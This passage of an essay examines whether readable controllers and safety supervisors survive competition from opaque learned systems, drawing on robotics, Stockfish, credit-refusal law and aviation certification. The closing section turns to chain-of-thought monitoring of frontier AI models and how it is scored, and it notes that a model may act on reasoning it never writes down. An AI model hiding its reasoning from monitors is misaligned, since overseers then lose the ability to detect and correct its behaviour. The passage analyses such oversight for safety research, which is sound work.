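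The engineers saved on tests, but they also had to write about 115,000 lines of mathematical models. We don't know what the same software would have cost to write conventionally, so we can't tell whether the tax was positive, and the case doesn't clearly pass the first test. It fails the second because the alternative was conventional code, which people can also read, rather than a neural network. Certification duties also limit the buyers' freedom to switch. The B method's record shows that proofs can be affordable on a large project, but it doesn't show that buyers would keep choosing proved software over an opaque rival.

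### Where learned policies won

All these examples come from designs that are still in use, which creates survivorship bias. If ten readable designs had faced opaque rivals and two had survived, a survey of working plants would find only those two. Much of the literature on PID also comes from people who work on it. A fair account has to include fields where engineers abandoned readable controllers.

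Learned policies have overtaken engineered controllers in legged locomotion and drone racing. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a neural policy that ran a four-legged robot at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.2 for the best earlier controller on that machine. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) found that a learned policy raced drones better than an engineered controller did. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report that their learned policy won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Speed was a measure of success in both fields, a crash usually damaged only the machine, and no technician had to keep the controller running for years.

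Song and colleagues explain that the engineered system limited what the drone could do because it first planned an explicit path and then tried to follow it. The learned policy went straight from the drone's state to its commands. The path was also the part that an engineer could most easily have inspected, so giving it up made the drone both faster and harder to understand.

These losses don't fully pass the three tests either, because they happened in research, where nobody was buying controllers. But they suggest that readable designs become less common where users value performance and don't need readability.

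### How long a niche can last

A readable controller can lose its niche even if its design doesn't change. Suppose, in the production line example, that a supplier starts diagnosing faults in its opaque controllers remotely, which cuts the extra repair time per fault from two hours to one. The readable controller now saves 20 hours a year instead of 40. That is less than the 30 hours' worth of extra output from the opaque controller, so the factory has a reason to switch to it.

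Cheaper general-purpose robots could have a similar effect on taught arms. DCNews cites a Bank of America estimate that humanoid deliveries will reach 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, while the International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029. The humanoid forecast is very uncertain because it assumes such rapid growth from about 7,000 sales, but production on that scale would probably lower prices. The federation also expects easier programming to reduce the cost of deploying robots. Readable designs will get some of that benefit, since a language model that writes robot programs saves an expert's time.

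Predictions that PID would soon disappear have a poor record. Skogestad (2025), in *Advanced PID control as agents for the future*, recalls that academics expected other controllers to replace it, first lead-lag compensators (another simple design), then MPC and now AI. Samad and colleagues surveyed 66 members of an international committee on industrial control in 2018. PID ranked first for current impact, which 91 per cent rated as high, against 62 per cent for MPC. For future impact, 85 per cent gave MPC a high rating and 78 per cent gave PID one.

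A shortage of expertise may be a greater threat, because a readable controller is only useful to people who can read it. If the technicians who understand a plant's loops retire and nobody replaces them, the plant has to call a consultant for either kind of controller, and the readable one loses much of its advantage. Van Niekerk and colleagues propose reducing this problem by using an AI system to find good settings for the PID controllers. Staff would then disconnect the AI, so the plant would need less tuning expertise and still run on fixed formulas.

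Even a lasting niche for readable controllers may protect people less than its size suggests. Suppose a plant has 900 readable loops, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and 100 learned controllers on harder jobs, each with a one-in-10,000 chance. The readable loops make up 90 per cent of the controllers but account for only about 8 per cent of expected accidents. If learned controllers take over the most dangerous decisions first, readable ones could keep nearly all of their market while most of the risk shifts to the learned ones.

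## Hybrids of readable and learned control

A machine can also combine readable and learned controllers. Such a hybrid could avoid the alignment tax if the learned part provides the performance and the readable part provides the safety. Whether this works depends on the readable part's role. In some hybrids, a learned controller runs the machine and the readable one takes over near a safety limit. In others, the readable part plans the steps and learned skills carry them out. The readable part can also be an older hand-written component left in a system where a network now does the important work.

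### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. In a University of Illinois dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) credits the architecture to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw presents it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

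In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but provably correct. A small, verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter anything, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter how many errors the fast program has.

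A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody knows what the correct command would be. Sha's system therefore rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others, including poor ones.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the parts. The complex controller does the machine's main job, and it can be a neural network because nobody has to prove anything about it. The safety controller is usually much simpler and only has to keep the machine out of trouble. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller, taking over from there, can keep the machine admissible from then on. A decision module repeats the same steps at short intervals:

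1. It reads the machine's current state and the complex controller's next command.
2. It predicts the state after one more interval under that command.
3. It checks whether the predicted state is recoverable.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it gives control to the safety controller.

### A cart approaching a wall

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate recoverable states with a car driving towards a wall. If the car is a distance d from the wall and can slow down at a rate a, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

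v_max = √(2·a·d)

Suppose a factory cart travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If it is still moving at that speed half a metre from a wall, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but a collision is already certain.

The decision module has to act before that point. If it checks the cart every T seconds and the cart is moving at a steady speed v, it should brake when

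d − v·T < v²/(2a)

With a check every 0.1 seconds, the cart moves 0.2 metres between checks. At 1.25 metres from the wall, the learned controller keeps control because the cart will still have 1.05 metres left at the next check. At 1.05 metres, waiting another interval would leave only 0.85 metres, too little to stop, so the brakes come on and the cart stops 5 centimetres from the wall. A module that checked only the current state would have waited another interval before braking, and the cart would have hit the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

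Engineers rarely know the braking rate exactly. If a wet floor could halve it and they program the module to assume the lower rate, the speed limit at any given distance falls by 29 per cent. Even if the learned controller follows the new limit perfectly, the last two metres before a stop at the wall take 2 seconds instead of 1.5. The extra half second adds 9 per cent to the time of a 10-metre run that starts at full speed, but only 1 per cent to that of a 100-metre run. This delay is the alignment tax if the cart meets the safety target with the module but would miss it with the learned controller alone.

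The tax therefore depends on how much time the robot spends near its limits. A delivery cart in a long corridor would lose very little performance, whereas a racing drone would lose performance almost continuously.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that, after the switch, return control as soon as the danger has passed from those that wait for a release condition, such as a person's approval. Returning control at once can make the machine alternate abruptly between two controllers, which wears out its parts. Waiting for a person takes up production time. If the cart stops once an hour and someone takes a minute to reset it, it loses 1.7 per cent of its working time.

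### When caution makes people switch the system off

An overcautious switch can reduce safety as well as performance, as the developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft recognised. Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot rather than a network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it.

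The system's requirements put preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up and lose its protection. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

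A late switch requires an accurate description of the recoverable states, which is easy for the cart and hard for most robots. The cart has two numbers to track, but an arm with seven joints has at least 14, a position and a speed for each joint. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods don't scale well to complex systems and may find a region much smaller than the true one, which makes the module interrupt the learned controller unnecessarily. One alternative is to simulate the emergency manoeuvre while the machine is running, but long simulations are more sensitive to errors. The problem is still open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, from October 2026, notes that switching rules based on a one-step prediction need little computation but can still be too conservative.

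### What a supervisor can't check

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module work correctly. They also need accurate measurements, as the route check in Xu and colleagues' harness did. If a learned detector places the wall half a metre too far away, the cart hits it at about 1.3 metres per second.

The supervisor can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. It can stop the cart from hitting a wall but can't check whether the cart is carrying the right box, so it can make the cart safer without making it aligned.

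Some newer supervisors aren't readable either. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors that detect when a learned policy is about to fail. One detects inconsistencies in the policy's behaviour over time, and another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. These monitors may catch failures that nobody could express as a distance or a speed. But when one neural network monitors another, the engineer has no short rule to check, and the system loses the main advantage of Simplex.

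### Readable plans and readable tools

Robotics researchers are also dividing the work by type of task. Fu and colleagues found that code handles long tasks well but is brittle when a robot has to adjust continuously to what it sees and touches, as when inserting a peg or pouring. As future work, they propose having a coding agent manage the task's logic and error recovery while a VLA carries out the fine motions.

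A program for inserting a peg might move the gripper above the hole, call the VLA with the instruction "insert the peg", measure the peg's height, and stop after three failed attempts. Before the run, an engineer could see when the VLA runs, what instruction it receives and what happens if it fails, but not how hard the robot will push. The program could limit the force, which would add a supervisor to the plan. But if the coding agent rewrites the program during the run, the engineer can check these things only afterwards.

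Ge and colleagues reverse the roles in their RoboDojo system, where an opaque model chooses among readable tools. The developers freeze the tools' code before the test, and conventional software checks each whole motion against the robot's physical limits before running it. A single call to the pick-and-place tool covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat.

This arrangement reduces the number of opaque decisions but makes each one more important. The models averaged 3.5 to 10 motion calls per episode, compared with 21 to 26 when they directed the gripper step by step. Each call lasted 29 to 72 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds under step-by-step control.

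Engineers can review and test the tools in advance. For example, one revision for folding clothes changed how the tool measures fabric height, so that the gripper lets go above a layer that is already folded. Anyone who reads the code can follow that change. There is no comparable explanation for why a model directed the gripper to pinch a shirt at the tip of the sleeve, where it closed on nothing.

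### Where the important decision lies

The results suggest that most of this system's failures come from the language models' opaque choices, not from the readable tools. A human operator using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes (92 per cent), while the four language models succeeded in 53 of 100. This is only one operator's record, but it shows that the tools were good enough for nearly every task when someone chose well.

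This can happen even if readable code controls the robot almost all the time. Suppose that a job takes five tool calls, and that in each call the model has a 2 per cent chance of making a wrong choice and the code has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. About 9.6 per cent of jobs will include a wrong choice and 0.5 per cent a code failure, so roughly 95 per cent of the failures will come from the model, which nobody can read.

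The share of readable code is therefore a poor measure of a hybrid's safety. It is more useful to identify which component could prevent each possible harm. For example, if a robot sorts brake parts into a tray for good ones and a bin for faulty ones, a checked motion tool can prevent the arm from hitting a worker. But readable motion code does not help keep a cracked part out of a car, because that depends on the choice between tray and bin.

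Engineers can move part of that choice back into code. The tool for the good tray could run only if a separate sensor finds the part's weight and dimensions within tolerance. The model would still choose a tray, but it could not use this tool to put a part that failed the check in the good one. The harness that Xu and colleagues tested works similarly, letting an agent propose any route but rejecting those too close to an obstacle.

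### How Stockfish lost its readable evaluation

If hybrids are only a step toward fully learned systems, they offer little protection against competition. The chess engine Stockfish is a well-documented case in which the readable part disappeared.

A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. Stockfish used to calculate these scores with formulas that experts had written from chess concepts. On 6 August 2020, its developers added a neural network that could also calculate them, and both methods were available, according to Stockfish's blog. According to the Chessprogramming wiki (2023), version 12, released on 2 September, was far stronger because of the network and further tuning.

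The two evaluations coexisted for almost three years. Soszynski, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, dates the removal of the hand-written one from the development version to 11 July 2023. A passage from the project's wiki, which the forum post *SF wiki exploration* quotes, gives August. The wiki also puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess, and the expected score of the stronger player is

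1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where a draw counts as half a point. A gap of 250 gives the stronger player about 81 per cent of the points. Stockfish's announcement of version 16.1, the first official release without the hand-written evaluation, describes the change as a move to a fully neural approach. The same release added a second network for positions that are easily decided, so the developers didn't keep a simple formula even for the easy cases.

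Stockfish comes closer to passing the three tests for a historical case than any of the industrial examples. Its readable evaluation was clearly worse, an opaque alternative was available in the same free program, and users could switch between them with a setting. But Stockfish's developers removed the readable evaluation themselves, so it isn't an example of a maker going out of business because its customers left.

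The performance gap doesn't fully explain the removal, because the developers could have kept the old evaluation as an option. One forum user argued for this, saying that it would not have weakened the engine. In reply, syzygy (2023) wrote that the old evaluation was a lot of code and that its removal was understandable. If that was the reason, the developers ended the hybrid to avoid maintaining a component that few people needed.

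Stockfish still contains important readable code. Its neural network scores positions, and a conventional search algorithm uses those scores to choose the move. The developers presumably kept the search algorithm because it helps the engine win, as no regulator required it.

### Why some readable parts stay

One possible explanation is that a readable part stays where removing it would forfeit something that a buyer, insurer or regulator demands, and disappears where only performance counts. Stockfish suggests two amendments. Upkeep counts as a cost, and a readable part that improves performance needs no outside protection. Developers then have a reason to keep the readable part if

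D > g + m

where D is what they would lose in sales, insurance or permission to operate by removing it, g is the value of the performance it costs, and m is the cost of maintaining it. If the part improves performance, g is negative. For Stockfish's old evaluation, D was close to zero. As an unused option it had a g of zero as well, so even a modest m was enough to tip the balance.

In aviation, D can be very large. Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network meets this threshold takes about 3/f trials without a failure, or about 3 billion flight hours. A fleet of 30,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 27 years to reach that total, and a major change to the network could restart the count.

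A checked backup controller offers a way around that. Hobbs and colleagues call runtime assurance a near-term path to certification for autonomous controllers, partly because engineers don't have to reverify the safety mechanism whenever the main controller changes. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle with conventional software. According to Sha, its main flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler backup can handle. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years.

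Cars are a harder test for this explanation. Tesla has said that version 12 of its driving software replaced hand-written control code with neural networks, though that doesn't establish that every hand-written safety function is gone. Mobileye has chosen to run a rule-based safety layer beside a learned driver, as has Nvidia in its work with Mercedes. All of these systems are for public roads, where buyers and regulators care about safety, so a general demand for safety can't explain why the companies chose differently.

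A demand for safety protects readable code more in aircraft than in cars, perhaps because a car maker with a large fleet can use driving data to try to show that its network is safe, even if no one can read the network. Suppose a regulator wants to see fewer than one serious failure in 10 million kilometres, which would take 30 million kilometres of driving to show. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 30 kilometres a day, would cover that distance in ten days, although the public would bear some of the risk while the maker collected the data. A maker with a small fleet, or one facing a much stricter target, has more reason to keep a layer that engineers can check directly. This explanation is a conjecture about the companies' motives.

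The explanation can also become circular, since one can always claim that someone wanted whatever survived. A test has to identify the demand before looking at what happens to the hybrid. The explanation would be doubtful if developers removed a readable supervisor while buyers or regulators still insisted on evidence that only the supervisor could provide, or if they kept an expensive one long after people had stopped asking for it. None of the cases here involves an insurer, so that part of the explanation remains untested.

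On this account, readable supervisors can last as long as they are the cheapest way to produce the evidence that someone demands. Hybrids that use code for planning are less likely to last, because their developers divided the work mainly for performance. If a learned policy becomes better at planning too, developers would have the same reason to give it the whole job, unless a customer insists on seeing the plan.

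## Rules that require transparency

Laws can make premise 5 of the competition argument false by changing what makers gain from a less safe design. Whether they also protect readable designs depends on the kind of rule. A design rule prescribes how to build the product. An evidence rule allows any design, provided the maker can prove or explain something about it. A harm rule makes the maker pay when the product hurts someone.

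Suppose two robot arms injure workers equally rarely, but the opaque one works faster. A design rule that requires readable control keeps the opaque arm off the market. A harm rule does nothing for the readable arm. If each arm causes one accident in 10,000 years of use and an accident costs its maker 5 million euros, both makers expect to pay 500 euros per arm per year. An evidence rule favours the readable arm only if

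E_opaque − E_readable > g

where each E is the cost per arm of producing the evidence and g is the value of the opaque arm's extra performance. If the evidence costs 9,000 euros for the opaque arm and 2,000 for the readable one, and the extra performance is worth 5,000, the readable arm has the advantage. If better testing tools cut the 9,000 to 6,000, it loses that advantage, although the law hasn't changed.

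### Giving reasons for a refused loan

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, American lenders that refuse credit have had to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the lender's qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The bureau doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, and it considers more than four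 unlikely to help.

This reveals much less than a readable model would. The applicant gets a few phrases and never sees the formula, even when the lender's own staff can read it.

Lenders have traditionally used a scorecard, which gives points for each part of a credit record and adds them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe how the points arise. Each characteristic, such as the share of a card limit in use, has several categories, and each category has a weight of evidence:

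WoE = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of other borrowers in the category)

If 30 per cent of past defaulters and 10 per cent of other borrowers used more than four fifths of their card limits, the weight for that category is ln 3, or 1.10. A regression then assigns each characteristic a coefficient. If the coefficient for card use is 0.8, this category adds 0.8 × 1.10, or 0.88, to the logarithm of the odds of default, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Lenders usually rescale these contributions so that safer borrowers get more points.

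Subtracting the applicant's points from those of a comparison group gives the reasons for a refusal. The bureau accepts either applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants as the comparison group. In this invented example, the pass mark is 155 and the applicant has 115 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
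| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Use of card limits | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Age of credit file | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 22 | 25 |

The applicant lost the most points on card limits (20) when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment history (30) when compared with everyone. The lender may lawfully list either reason first, so even a fully readable model doesn't determine which one is the main reason, though a clerk can check both answers in a minute.

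### What complex models add

More complex models perform modestly better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 study in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. If each borrower who defaulted were paired at random with one who repaid, an ensemble would correctly rate the defaulter as riskier in three to five more pairs out of every hundred. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites tests from 1996 and 2000 in which neural networks also did somewhat better than linear scoring models.

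A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a bank. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites research in which machine learning could cut a bank's regulatory capital requirement by 12.4 to 17 per cent. For a bank required to hold 1 billion euros against its loans, that would free at least 124 million. The paper also reports that 54 per cent of European banks used AI in credit scoring by November 2024, but that logistic regression and similar models were still the main methods for estimating default risk.

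Better-designed readable models may narrow the gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* uses a complex model to find the most useful inputs, then trains a readable model only on those. This reportedly removed more than 80 per cent of the inputs without losing accuracy. Other researchers keep a logistic regression and add a few effects extracted from decision trees. As with robots, the tax depends on how much work goes into the readable model.

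### Reasons computed afterwards

A lender that prefers a complex model can compute reasons for its decisions afterwards. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
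2. Replace the reference's values with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, and record how much each change raises the predicted risk.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors and average each factor's contribution.
4. Report the factors with the largest averages.

The averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the difference in risk score between the two profiles. A notice based on them can still be unhelpful. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of card limits raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5, each independently. Whichever of the two interacting factors changes second is credited with the whole 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and recent applications.

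Suppose the applicant has to lower the score by 3.5 to get the loan. Correcting either of the reported factors alone wouldn't be enough, but correcting either unreported one would. The applicant would have no reason to check the card figure, even if it was a clerical mistake. A scorecard that only adds points can't have this problem, because no factor's effect depends on another's.

The leading reason for a refusal can also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a refused applicant had a serious recent late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Late payment was the leading reason when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. The comparison was then limited to those with more similar payment histories, who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, and credit use became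 the leading reason for the same applicant under the same model.

Auditors can't just pick the most faithful explanation either, because the usual tests of faithfulness conflict. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the reported factors and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model adds the same penalty whether one or both of two factors are bad. If both are bad and the notice names only one, the explanation gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because that factor alone triggers the whole penalty. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because the other factor still triggers the penalty when the named one is removed.

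FinRegLab, a research organisation that tested explanation tools for lenders, found that some gave reliable information about complex models. But no tool was best at every task, and users had to interpret the output carefully because many inputs were correlated. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites evidence that small changes in the data can substantially alter explanations, which is a particular concern for refusal notices.

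### The withdrawn guidance

For three years the CFPB took a strict public position on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they cannot then give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Lenders could not use their lack of understanding of their own models as a defence. An endnote added that explanations computed after a decision are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them. It noted that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

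The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed vague reasons for refusing credit, stating that lenders could not just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents in all. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. According to a summary of the CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau generally no longer wanted to issue guidance and did not dispute the documents' content.

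The notice requirement still applies. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the statute and the official interpretation did not change, and that a 2026 revision of Regulation B kept the requirement. The circulars had never created legal obligations. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply the law to complex models, and they probably fear enforcement less. Consumers' lawyers may still cite the old reasoning. The National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so and calls many of the documents useful in litigation (NCLC, 2025).

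### Did the law keep scorecards in use?

Credit scoring meets the three tests for a historical case better than most of the industrial examples do. Scorecards are somewhat less accurate than the best alternatives, and opaque models are available to lenders. Lenders are also free to switch, as long as they can give reasons for their decisions. Yet scorecards are still widespread.

The notice duty is only one possible reason that logistic regression persists. Others are that banks already have staff who understand scorecards and that supervisors examine the models banks use to calculate their capital. The European figures also come from banks that the American law mostly doesn't cover. A better test would compare the models lenders use to refuse applicants with those the same lenders use for marketing, where they don't owe anyone a reason. If scorecards were much more common in refusals, the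 notice duty would be a likely explanation.

The law more clearly created a demand for explanations. Since it accepts any model whose reasons are accurate, a bank can keep its complex model and pay for a method of explaining it, as the Wells Fargo proposal illustrates, which reduces E_opaque. The law has protected scorecards only to the extent that accurate reasons remain harder to get from other models. Vague enforcement weakens that protection too, because inaccurate reasons are easy to produce.

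### Software for aircraft

Aviation regulators demand much more evidence. Makers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. Level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D, where a failure would be minor.

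Two of its rules suit readable code particularly well. The first is traceability, which means engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement has to be justified or removed. The second is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software permits reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground, the lever is back and the engine is running. Testing four of the eight combinations is enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. With n such conditions, the minimum is n + 1 tests.

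This work is expensive, and changing the software means repeating part of it. Estimates of the extra cost are a poor basis for calculating an alignment tax, because they come largely from consultants and tool vendors and range from a few tens of per cent to more than double the cost of ordinary software.

A neural network can satisfy the coverage demand very easily, because the code that runs it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A couple of inputs may exercise every line and both outcomes of the comparison with zero, whether the network has a hundred weights or a billion. Engineers then learn almost nothing from full coverage about what the network will do, because the weights determine its behaviour. Traceability fails more visibly, since no engineer can name the requirement that a particular weight implements.

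Regulators have responded by looking for other evidence, and neither EASA nor the FAA has proposed that a network's weights be readable. Under EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, developers trace requirements to data. They define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and measure how well the trained network performs on cases it hasn't seen. EASA published a formal proposal for AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and was still consulting on it in early 2026. The proposal concentrates on systems that assist or work with people rather than ones that act on their own. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan rather than a set of accepted methods. It favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning.

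DO-178C has therefore favored conventional code so far, because developers of neural networks have had no settled way to produce equivalent evidence. If learning assurance becomes an accepted route, the only advantage left to conventional code will be the difference in cost. Hobbs and colleagues recommend supervising the network and giving it a simple backup, an approach that could gain acceptance sooner.

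The standard also can't guarantee that the requirements are right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading from a single sensor could make a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. It was conventional software, and its main defect was in its specification. Reviewers could have found that defect only by questioning the specification.

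### Robots sold in Europe

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets specific duties for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close, an outside body must assess it before sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement. It must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The wording is unclear on whether a network that stays fixed after training counts as self-evolving.

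The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including documentation, logs, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 counted machinery among those products.

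Both laws mainly require evidence, and neither requires a readable controller. Most of the burden falls on safety functions, so a maker can avoid much of it by using a conventional program to stop the arm and a VLA to perform the task. The laws will probably preserve a small readable supervisor, like the one in the Simplex architecture, but do little to encourage readable task programs. That may be a reasonable outcome if injuries are the main concern.

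### Objections to relying on rules

Rules can lock in inferior technology. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, reduces that risk by letting mathematical proof replace some testing, much as B-method proofs replaced unit tests on the Paris metro. If DO-178C accepted only tests, developers would have no reason to adopt a better method. Evidence rules can adapt because they specify what a maker must establish and can accept new ways of establishing it. Design rules carry more risk because a law that required decision trees, for example, would exclude a neural network even after someone had proved it safer. Even with evidence rules, useful networks in aviation may have to wait years for accepted methods.

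A lender can also send the required notice without telling the applicant why the loan was refused, by ticking the nearest box on a sample form. Applicants can rarely detect this, so the rule works only if someone can inspect the model. As an example of what an investigation can uncover, Circular 2023-03 cites the Federal Trade Commission's 2008 allegation that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit based partly on where they shopped, including pawn shops and nightclubs. Such investigations are harder when the model is more complex, which is an argument for requiring lenders to validate their explanations in advance.

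Governments may relax rules under competitive pressure, and credit law offers a recent example. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which could make a lending policy unlawful for its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*, the bureau said that fear of such claims might deter lenders from developing innovative policies. The EU has also postponed its AI duties, which gives opaque systems more time on the market.

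Some parts of the law are harder to change than others. The bureau could withdraw its circulars in a day, but the duty to give reasons survived because it is in a statute. States can also replace some of what the federal government removes. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own standard for unequal effects in credit decisions, and that a lawsuit against the federal revision is going ahead. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. These examples show that state law can fill a gap, but they concern discrimination rather than explanation, so they don't show that state law will keep models readable.

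By moving abroad, a company can escape rules that apply where it develops its product more easily than rules that apply where it sells. The Machinery Regulation covers a robot sold in the EU wherever its maker is based. In aviation, for example, China and European authorities grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Boeing still needed approval from EASA, which carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. A factory owner has more freedom than an airline, however, because the factory can move to a country where the faster, opaque robot is legal and export the goods it makes.

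## How far the robot case carries over to frontier AI models

The alignment tax argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and robot arms are only a stand-in for them. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights, but people can often read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Developers use monitors, usually other AI models, to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its visible reasoning. It is the closest equivalent to the readability of a robot program, but it offers less assurance because a model can act on considerations it never wrote down, whereas a program determines what the robot does.

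### What monitoring costs

To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives one model a task and asks a second model a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the first model's answer. The second model sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results with a score:

g-mean² = share of true cases detected × share of false cases cleared

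A monitor that flags 80 per cent of runs with misbehaviour and leaves 90 per cent of runs without misbehaviour unflagged scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it leaves none unflagged.

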